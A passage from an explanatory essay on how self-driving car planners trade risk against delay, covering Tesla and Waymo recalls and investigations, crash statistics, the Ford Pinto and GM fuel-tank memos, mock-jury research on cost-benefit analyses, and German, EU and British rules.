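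Because the checks come before the final choice, they remove paths without ranking the rest. If one path passes a broken-down car with 50 cm to spare and another with 1.5 metres, and both clear the collision check, how much the extra metre counts depends on how the system ranks the remaining paths.

### Explaining a learned planner's decisions

If the learned part of the planner makes most of the choices, it would help to know its reasons. In September 2026, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the robotaxi company Motional published a method for identifying them, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives Motional's account of the system.

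The researchers started with a planner that had learned from human driving through inverse reinforcement learning. They replaced its last stage, which scored the possible paths, with two stages. The first recognises concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second uses those concepts to score the paths, and the car displays the concepts as it drives. Tomov calls these explanations causally faithful because the displayed concepts determine the decision. A language model that described the car's behaviour afterwards could give a plausible reason that had not affected the decision.

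MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained the network on 130 million labelled examples. Tomov puts the resulting difference in driving performance at less than 1 per cent.

The researchers tested the explanations with a safety driver in a real car, using an older experimental planner with known weaknesses. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

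In another test, a separate emergency braking system stopped the car every time it came to a cyclist, because the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist until the display showed otherwise, and was then more careful around the cyclist. MIT News also reports that in larger online studies with recordings from Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

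These tests measured whether people could predict the car's actions, not whether they knew what risk it accepts. "Close to cyclist" identifies a factor in the decision but does not give the chance of hitting the cyclist, the likely injury or the delay the planner would accept to avoid a collision. Two cars could both display those words while one passed one metre from the cyclist and the other passed two metres away. An engineer might measure how much each concept changes a path's score, but would still need a probability of harm to calculate an implied value of life. The stage that recognises the concepts is also a trained network, so the display can show that the system classified something as a stopped vehicle without explaining why.

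The method is therefore better at revealing errors than values. It still helps with inferring values from behaviour, because an observer who saw the car stop for the cyclist every time would have wrongly concluded that the planner was cautious.

### Do hybrids get the best of both?

The case for hybrids is that each part makes up for the other's weakness. A learned planner can merge into dense traffic or respond to a hesitant driver, which are hard to write rules for. Fixed checks, which people can inspect, protect against its occasional wild mistakes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It combined a rule-based planner with a learned one, verified their proposed paths centrally and picked between them at every step. In simulation, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination caused 16. On a benchmark of unusual and highly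 interactive scenes, the combination scored 22.8 per cent higher than the better of the two planners.

The same figures also support the main objection, since verification did not prevent about two-thirds of the at-fault collisions. Le Large and colleagues call verification a safety floor and attribute the performance gain to the choice between paths.

A floor has little effect on ordinary driving, where the value of life matters most often. In the parked bus example, a learned planner that passes the bus at 50 km/h and one that slows to 30 km/h can both satisfy every check, unless the checks assume that someone will step out. The planner's learned weights determine its speed, without anyone having set V. In the following-distance example, a policy that keeps 44 metres behind the next car and one that keeps 70 metres both pass the checks, although the second leaves much more room for an unexpected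 stop.

Designers can tighten the checks until they also cover everyday risk. The safe gap then approaches 68 metres and the car crawls past every bus. Mobileye limited its assumptions to avoid such overcautious driving. The learned planner would also have little left to decide. A limit during training, like Li and Okhrin's, covers everyday risk, but it applies to an average and depends on how well the policy has learned it. A developer could use both kinds of limit but would still have to justify the numbers in each.

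In January 2026, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, announced another layer that would handle slower reasoning about context, separately from fast, safety-critical decisions (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). As more layers share a decision, it becomes harder to tell which one accounts for the car's caution.

In the cyclist test, the fixed system worked, but it hid the fault in the learned planner and acted only when the car was already close. If the emergency brake had failed, only the safety driver could have stopped the car, and that driver had trusted the planner to respond to the cyclist until seeing the display. A planner that needs correcting at every cyclist has a dangerous risk tolerance, even if the car has never hit one. Companies could detect this dependence on fixed checks by recording how often the checks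 overrule the planner's first choice.

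## Driving styles in Tesla and Waymo fleets

Tesla and Waymo have put many cars with self-driving software on public roads, and American regulators have pressed both companies to change how those cars drive. In 2022, Tesla made an early correction to a behavior that engineers had written into the code. Later corrections at both companies involve software that depends much more on training.

Neither company publishes its reward weights or the risks its cars estimate, so outsiders can't work out an implied value of life from these cases. They can still compare how the companies corrected each kind of behaviour and how to tell whether the correction worked.

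### Tesla's rolling stop

At an all-way stop, a common type of American junction, every driver must stop before going on, but many only slow down. In October 2020 Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop" that let its cars do the same. It was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

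- The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The threshold of 5.6 mph is almost exactly 2.5 metres a second, so the engineers presumably wrote it in metric units. The feature saved little time at each junction, because a car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses only about 1.25 seconds by stopping from that speed, plus the time it stands still.

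These conditions are constraints rather than costs, but they are imprecise. Tesla's report does not define a "relevant" pedestrian or "sufficient" visibility, or give the probability at which the software would rule out a pedestrian. As The Drive pointed out, the rule assumes that the car correctly recognises everything around it.

Drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" profile saw a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops", but people crossing the junction were not warned or given a choice.

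Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars, which received the fix as a software update. Tesla knew of no crash or injury from the feature. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear. Musk may have had a typical speed in mind, but the software allowed up to 5.6 mph, at which a car has nearly eight times as much kinetic energy as at 2 mph. Readers of the recall report could see the difference because the threshold was a number.

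Tesla disabled the rolling-stop feature from firmware version 2021.44.30.15 onwards. An engineer can confirm this in the code, and a tester can confirm it by driving an updated car up to a quiet all-way stop. NHTSA did not have to show that rolling stops had hurt anyone, or estimate how often they would, because most states require a full stop and Tesla had deliberately written software that let cars roll through.

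However, deleting the rule did not guarantee full stops. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, partly because they might not stop completely at junctions, according to Fortune (2023). A company can be sure it has deleted a rule, but other parts of the software may still produce the same behaviour.

### From driving code to neural networks

Version 12 of Tesla's FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single neural network for city driving, according to its release notes. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips.

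If most drivers in the training clips roll through stop signs, the network can learn to do the same without anyone deciding that it should. The company then has no list of conditions to send to a regulator and no feature to switch off. It can retrain the network, for example on more clips of drivers who stop completely, but this may alter other habits too, so engineers have to measure the effect at many junctions. It can also add a rule that makes the car stop completely at the line. This rule is easy to read but works only where the car recognises the stop sign.

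Drivers can still choose between styles. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to a list that already included Chill, Standard and Hurry. According to the release notes, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information about the profile.

The warning about rolling stops at least identified a specific manoeuvre. A driver who selects Mad Max learns roughly how the car will behave, but not how much risk the extra speed adds or who will bear it. Tesla has not explained how the software implements the profiles. Hurry and Mad Max might differ in a few hand-written speed settings, in a driving style the network has learned, or in both. Each case would need a different correction if the profile proved too dangerous.

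### The red-light investigation

NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Tesla's FSD on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 cars have had the software. It lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

The most common reports were of cars driving through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Six of the red-light incidents ended in a crash with another vehicle, and four of those crashes injured someone. In some cases the car apparently stopped at the light, then set off while it was still red.

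Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but does not describe the fix. If Tesla corrected its map of the junction, cars would drive as before elsewhere. If it retrained the network, the change might also help at similar junctions, but this would need to be tested. Disabling the rolling stop removed the feature at every all-way stop in the country, but good driving in Joppa does not show that the cars drive well at other junctions.

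The violations may come from perception errors rather than FSD's risk tolerance. Some owners complained that the car had failed to detect or display the colour of the light correctly. Changing how a car weighs delay against danger will not stop it from running a red light that it mistakes for green.

To find the causes, NHTSA needed far more information than it had for the rolling-stop recall, where Tesla could explain the cause by listing seven conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla eleven detailed questions that December, when the agency had 62 complaints. For each crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the software perceived and planned to do. It asked for every relevant test and software change, with any evidence that the change had made violations rarer. It also asked how consistently FSD obeys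 traffic laws.

Tesla faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer fully, but it could ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, so the public may never see the most useful ones. Federal crash records are also heavily redacted, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from them.

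The answers were due on 19 January 2026. By April, Tesla and NHTSA had held a series of meetings about the violations, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The investigation had apparently led to no recall by late 2026, more than a year after it opened. By contrast, Tesla had agreed to disable the rolling stop ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA. The newer investigation has taken longer partly because 58 varied incidents are harder to investigate than one feature, whatever kind of software is involved. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

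The person behind the wheel remains legally responsible when FSD is driving, so NHTSA is concentrating on whether drivers get enough warning to step in. That approach does not help with Tesla's driverless Robotaxis, which have no driver to warn. In October 2026 the agency opened a file on a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). If the claim is correct, a fixed check might be enough to solve the problem, because a school-zone limit is already a number, but the car would still have to know when the zone was active.

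### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's taxis have no supervising driver, so the company itself has to strike the right balance between caution and progress. Waymo says that a large model, trained in simulation, proposes how to drive, and that another model, the critic, identifies poor driving for it to learn from. A separate layer in the car checks the proposed paths. Waymo also puts its software through what it calls a "rigorous safety review". It has not published the rewards it uses in training or the limits the checking layer enforces.

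In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had deliberately made its cars in San Francisco drive more assertively. The change was not necessarily for the worse, since a hesitant car can block a junction or tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. But other road users had to learn about it from how the cars behaved. If Waymo had made the change by lowering a published penalty, road users could have compared the old and new values.

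Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix has worked. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin, Texas. The company updated its software in November and filed a recall in December, but the city's school district reported further violations after Waymo told it about the updates. The legal rule is as simple as the one for a stop sign, but it is harder to follow because the car has to recognise a stopped bus from many angles and keep waiting until the children are clear.

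### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted.

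Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides over safety problems.

The ban works like a coded rule placed on top of a learned planner. Nobody had written an instruction to drive into construction zones that the department could order Waymo to delete, so it banned the cars from freeways instead. Compliance is easy to check because people can see a Waymo on a freeway, but the ban also prevents the many freeway trips that the cars would have driven safely.

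The ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Construction crews arrange cones and signs in many different ways, so a successful test at the sites of the earlier incidents would not be enough. Waymo would have to show that its cars can also handle unfamiliar closures.

At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and that one had no fix yet. Tesla could announce a fix when it recalled its rolling-stop feature, because the fix was to turn the feature off.

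### Waymo's crash record

Despite these problems, Waymo has a very good crash record. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three instead of 58. These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

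The company adjusted the figures for human drivers to account for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Those figures cover ordinary streets but not freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about the roads that California has closed to its cars.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

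The two analyses disagree about individual cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. The IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. In Austin it found 4 per cent more crashes than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the differences between cities may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

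The percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers also depends on how dangerous those drivers are. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but Waymo's estimates for human drivers were 6.71 and 1.95. The larger reduction in San Francisco therefore does not mean that Waymo's cars drive more cautiously there.

### Does a good record make the trade-off matter less?

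Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, objects that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). This is a strong argument for letting the cars operate. Putting a value on life is meant to prevent deaths and injuries at a reasonable cost, and a fleet that avoids 55 serious crashes has done that, even if nobody outside the company knows how its planner weighs such crashes. Banning the fleet until the company disclosed every weight would probably leave more people injured.

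But the comparison is only with human drivers, and Streetsblog USA considers that far too low a bar. A car can be much safer than a person and still take risks that a slightly slower car would avoid. An average also conceals who bears the remaining risk. Waymo's own figures for different kinds of injury crash vary widely:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
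| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. The IIHS also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, so in most of the remaining rear-end crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. Google's early test cars had the same problem, and braking style may again partly explain it. There are still fewer of these crashes than with human drivers, but the reduction is much smaller than for crashes involving pedestrians.

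A change that harmed one group would also barely affect the average. If Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes doubled from 7 to 14, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall by less than one percentage point. Waymo deserves credit for publishing separate figures for each group, which would eventually reveal such a change.

Other companies publish much less than Waymo. They have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Tesla promotes FSD with safety statistics, but these appear to be misleading and incomplete, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which cites a Reuters investigation. A safety record that is in doubt cannot substitute for knowledge of the trade-off.

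Even with reliable crash records, it takes time to detect the effect of a change in driving style. Waymo has had about one pedestrian injury crash for every 39 million miles, or about one every ten weeks at the 4 million miles a week it has reported. If a more assertive software release doubled that rate to one every five weeks, Waymo would need many months of driving to distinguish the increase from chance.

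## How juries treat a written value of life

Even a fleet with a safety record as good as Waymo's will sometimes kill someone. In the United States, the victim's family can then ask a jury for compensatory damages, which make up for the loss, and punitive damages, which punish a company for reckless or malicious conduct and discourage others from copying it. A company that hard-codes a value of life has to consider how jurors would react to the number. People who expect jurors to be appalled usually cite two old documents in which employees of Ford and General Motors (GM) priced a death by fire at $200,000.

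### Ford's memo

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages.

The popular story that Ford found it cheaper to let people burn than to spend $11 a car on a safer Pinto draws on a real calculation, which two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, made in 1973. Viscusi (2015) reprints their figures in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. They expected a design change to prevent 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of about $50 million. The change would have cost $137.5 million, at $11 for each of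 12.5 million vehicles. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the cost if each life had been valued above about $690,000.

Ford carried out the study in Grush and Saunby's memo because it expected a new federal safety rule, not to decide where to put the Pinto's fuel tank. The study dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered far more vehicles than Pintos alone. Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto and its sister model involved about 1.4 million cars, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). Gray's car dated from October 1971, before the memo existed.

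Viscusi writes that the memo was used in court to portray Ford as callous. However, the California Court of Appeal's summary of the facts in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) concentrates on other evidence and does not mention a value of life. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's tank could rupture at 21 mph. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 mph, slightly faster than the one that killed Gray. Senior managers knew the test results, and in April 1971 some of them discussed a report on how much Ford would save by postponing even minimal repairs.

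The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. The original award is still better known. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) corrected a *Los Angeles Times* report that the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million.

The Pinto was not unusually prone to fatal fires overall. *Polishing up the Pinto*, which draws on research by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, gives a yearly rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million small cars. But the Pinto's rate of fatal fires after rear-end collisions was about 22 per cent higher than that of other compact cars. The popular story is wrong about the memo, but Ford did sell a car with a known weakness that it could have fixed cheaply.

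### General Motors' memo

In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey estimated that preventing fatal fuel fires would be worth $2.20 per new car to GM, valuing each death at $200,000. He added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life" and that no design could prevent every fire.

In 1999, lawyers used this memo against GM on behalf of six people who were severely burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensatory damages and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The punitive award later fell to around $1 billion, according to *Polishing up the Pinto*.

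Ivey's memo covered fuel fires of every kind, so it was more relevant to the Malibu than Ford's rollover study was to the Pinto. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. Viscusi, an economist, thinks GM was right to use numbers but set its value of life far too low. GM's figure was closer to what courts award a family for lost income than to what people would pay to reduce a small risk. At $7 million per life, the value economists favoured around the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car. But that comparison applies a value in 2000 dollars to a 1973 calculation. In 1973 dollars, the benefit would have been about $20 a car, still more than twice the cost of moving the tank.

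### Testing the number on mock jurors

Both juries also saw badly burned victims and heard about a cheap repair, so neither verdict shows whether the written number made the jury angrier. Viscusi (2000) tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* with almost 500 adults eligible for jury service.

Each participant read one version of a case about a car with a defective electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have prevented ten burn deaths at a cost of $400 a car, or $40 million in all. The company had adopted a safer design only after the case, and courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensatory damages. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported a follow-up with 206 more people.

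| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensatory award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the official figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
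| Analysis, with an explanation of why such analyses are useful (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the official figure valued ten lives at $3 million each, or $30 million in total. This was less than the $40 million cost of changing the design, so by the regulator's own rule it was right to keep the old one. Participants were no less willing to punish it, and their median award was ten times as high as for a company that had analysed nothing. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor: participants started from that number and chose a larger one to give the company a stronger reason to improve safety.

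The company fared best when participants read its explanation that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability control, and that other design changes might save more lives for less money. Even then, about three-quarters of them wanted to punish the company, and the median award fell only to the level given when the company had done no analysis.

### How strong is the evidence?

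The tenfold difference in medians exaggerates the effect. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, also gives the geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of very large awards. This average was only about one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Raising the value of life from $800,000 to the official figure increased the geometric mean by 20 per cent. People probably prefer round sums, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from $1 million to $10 million.

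The company's decision is also debatable. Feigenson notes that the cost of saving a life, $4 million, was close to the official value of $3 million, so participants may have thought the safer design well worth having. The figure Viscusi uses to criticise GM, $7 million per life, supports that view. At that value, ten lives are worth $70 million, so the company should have spent the $40 million to save them.

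Viscusi blames hindsight for jurors' hostility to such analyses. He argues that jurors compare a dead person with a cheap repair instead of weighing costs and risks across every car sold. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point about an escalator accident, writing that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability". MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results for the sake of argument but questions this explanation. Hindsight bias means overestimating how likely an accident seemed beforehand. All the participants knew that people had died, and Viscusi did not show that those who read about an analysis thought the deaths had been more likely than other participants did. MacCoun suggests that risk analysis may instead clash with ordinary ideas of justice and blame, in which case teaching jurors about probability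 would not change their minds.

Feigenson adds a simpler possibility, that participants reacted as they did because a car company, deaths from burns and a cost-benefit analysis reminded them of the Pinto. A case about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian might not bring the Pinto to mind.

Real juries could be harsher than the table suggests, because the participants answered alone. In a separate experiment that Feigenson reviews, the members of more than 500 six-person mock juries each chose an award and then discussed the case together. When a jury awarded punitive damages, the sum exceeded the median of its members' own choices 83 per cent of the time. ExxonMobil partly sponsored the research in the book Feigenson reviews, which includes Viscusi's experiment. Feigenson nonetheless judges the work on its merits.

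### Do trained weights hide the trade-off?

These results suggest that juries punish a company more severely when it has put a price on life and then declined to pay for safety. A hard-coded V is such a price, so a driving-software company that wants to limit its damages has a reason to leave the trade-off in the trained weights, where no price is written down.

GM's later conduct suggests that companies do become wary of writing things down. In 2014 it began recalling cars whose ignition switches could cut the power and stop the airbags from working. GM had known about the defect for at least seven years and had linked it to 13 deaths. Viscusi found no sign in the 315-page report GM commissioned that anyone had systematically weighed the risk against the cost. In an internal memo, GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "deathtrap". Viscusi suspects that GM learned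 this caution from its losses in court, but concedes that the causal link is unknown.

Avoiding those words did not protect GM. The regulator attached the list of them to the order that fined GM $35 million, and the press reported a 2005 email in which an engineering manager priced a better switch at 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. A proper calculation might have helped GM make a better decision. At $9.1 million per life, the official value when Viscusi wrote, preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million, more than the $100 million that GM in 2007 expected a recall to cost.

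A company with a trained policy would also leave written evidence. In American lawsuits, each side can generally demand the other's relevant documents before trial. These could include the reward weights, which an expert could use to calculate an exchange rate between collisions and delay for the jury. In the University of Tartu's self-play reward, the direct penalty for a collision equaled the penalty for 22 cents' worth of delay, which would sound far worse than $14.2 million per life. The company could truthfully reply that a reward weight does not determine how the finished car drives, but that might not reassure a jury.

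Test results could do more damage. Suppose simulations showed that one version of a policy saved 20 seconds a trip but hit more pedestrians than another, and managers released the faster one. A lawyer could argue, as in the Pinto case, that the company knew of the danger and rejected a safer option, without needing a value of life. In another case that Viscusi describes, a Ford memo had recommended postponing safety devices to save $20.9 million, and the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. A company could avoid creating such evidence only by not testing, which would be dangerous and would not look much better, since 85 per cent of the participants who read about a company with no analysis still wanted to punish it.

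Companies therefore have an incentive to avoid a written value, but it is weaker than it first appears. With trained weights, there is no sum of money for a lawyer to read aloud. But none of these experiments asked jurors about a self-driving car, so it is uncertain whether they would be more lenient towards a trained policy. They might see the missing number as an attempt to dodge responsibility.

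### The negligence formula

Leaving V out of the car does not keep a value of life out of court. American courts often define negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. For the car passing the parked bus, slowing down costs 0.8 cents of time and, at the official American value, removes 2.1 cents of expected loss, so keeping up speed would be negligent.

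A planner with a hard-coded V makes the same comparison. If its V and its probabilities are right, it will take every precaution the formula requires. A company with a trained policy would have to find a value for L after the crash and hope that the car had driven as if it used the same value. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that California's product law encourages manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, but Schwartz believed that many companies hesitate to do so because juries find it unconscionable.

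Jurors do not apply the formula reliably. In an experiment Feigenson describes, 84 per cent of participants voted for punitive damages against an airline that had declined to make a repair, even though the repair cost more than the expected accident losses. Feigenson partly defends them, arguing that a company might reasonably spend a little more than the formula requires when many lives are at stake. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that jurors made particularly large errors when an accident was unlikely but would cause very large losses, as is true of most of the dangers a planner has to weigh. State judges made fewer errors. MacCoun doubts that judges are less prone to hindsight bias than juries, because the studies compared judges with individual jurors, and groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals.

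*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes using software to apply the formula to self-driving cars and decide whether a crash was reasonably foreseeable, a legal test that limits which harms a company must answer for. Experts would first define how a reasonable self-driving car behaves in a given kind of scene. The burden is the difference in expected reward, or cost, between driving that way and driving as the actual car did. The probability covers what could happen from a moment when the car could still act. The loss comes from a table of average costs, which lists a death at $1,869,000.

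In their example, a child runs into the road after a ball, either on a quiet street or on a busy highway:

| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of what the car did | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of stopping abruptly | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Probability × loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Reasonably foreseeable? | Yes | No |

The burden of stopping on the highway is so high because another vehicle might hit the car from behind and kill its passenger. The figure of 1,914,000 apparently treats that death as certain. If the probability of death were below about 46 per cent, the burden would be less than 868,190 and the answer would change to yes. The probability is far lower than that in most rear-end collisions.

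The $1,869,000 value is also low, about 13 per cent of the official value of a statistical life (VSL). It is an average economic cost, so it has much the same fault that Viscusi found in the Ford and GM memos.

Another problem is that the burden depends on the company's own reward. If the reward gave 42 times as much weight to time and comfort, the burden of stopping on the quiet street would exceed the expected loss, and the child's death would count as unforeseeable. Kraus and colleagues recognise that burden and loss have to be on the same scale. A court would need to take that scale from a source other than the company's reward, so that a company could not excuse its cars by valuing speed more highly.

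### Legal protection for the official value

Viscusi wants companies to use the official VSL and receive legal protection in return. If a company followed the government's procedures and found that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, it could show its analysis to the jury, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it on their own. If the analysis favoured the measure and the company left it out anyway, the protection would not apply. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, and approval could give them a defence against negligence claims.

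Viscusi would use the same value to set the punishment. If misconduct was certain to come to light, the total damages for a death would equal the VSL. If it had a one in ten chance of coming to light, the total would be ten times the VSL, so that a company could not expect to save money by hiding a defect. Jurors would no longer have to choose a sum by looking at a company's profits or advertising budget, as they did in the Malibu case.

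A regulator could easily check a hard-coded V against the official figure, but could not easily check the planner's probabilities. A company with a trained policy would have no V to submit. To qualify, it would presumably have to measure the values of life implied by the policy's driving, so it would have a reason to produce the kind of document that juries now punish.

The proposal suits car design better than driving. Viscusi reasons that car buyers both pay for safety features and are protected by them, so the value of a statistical life reflects a trade-off that informed buyers would make for themselves. But when a self-driving car passes a parked bus at full speed, its passenger saves time while a pedestrian bears most of the risk. After a crash, the pedestrian's lawyers might be unable to show the jury how the company had calculated that trade-off.

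## What German, European and British rules allow

Regulators can examine a car's trade-off between risk and time before the car carries passengers, while juries judge it after a crash. None of the rules in the table sets a value of life for self-driving cars or forbids a company to use the same value for everybody. German and EU law do forbid some differences in how a car treats people.

| Rules | Different values for different people | How officials check | Who must justify the risk |
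|---|---|---|---|
| German law of 2021 and decree of 2022 | No weighting by personal characteristics, and no priority for passengers | Documents and tests | The manufacturer |
| EU regulation of 2022 | The same two bans | Documents, tests and data from cars in use | The manufacturer |
| British Act of 2024 | No specific ban | Comparison with careful and competent drivers | The company authorised to run the system |
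| UN Regulation 157 | No specific ban | Tests with numerical limits | The manufacturer |
| US federal guidance | No specific ban | No approval before sale | Nobody in advance |

### Germany's Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Rule 2 puts the protection of people ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". It also makes licensing conditional on a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated cars must be expected to do less harm than human drivers.

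Taken literally, the first half of Rule 2 would forbid any V in a cost function, because V lets a large enough saving in time outweigh a small risk to a person. The rest of the report is less strict. Rule 3 accepts "technologically unavoidable residual risks" if the overall balance is positive. The Ethics Commission also says, when discussing whether people may override a safer machine, that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. These passages do not determine how fast a car should pass a parked bus. The risk at 50 km/h is avoidable because the car could slow down, but so is almost every risk in driving.

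When a crash is unavoidable, the rules require the car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it may not "offset" victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the same rule.

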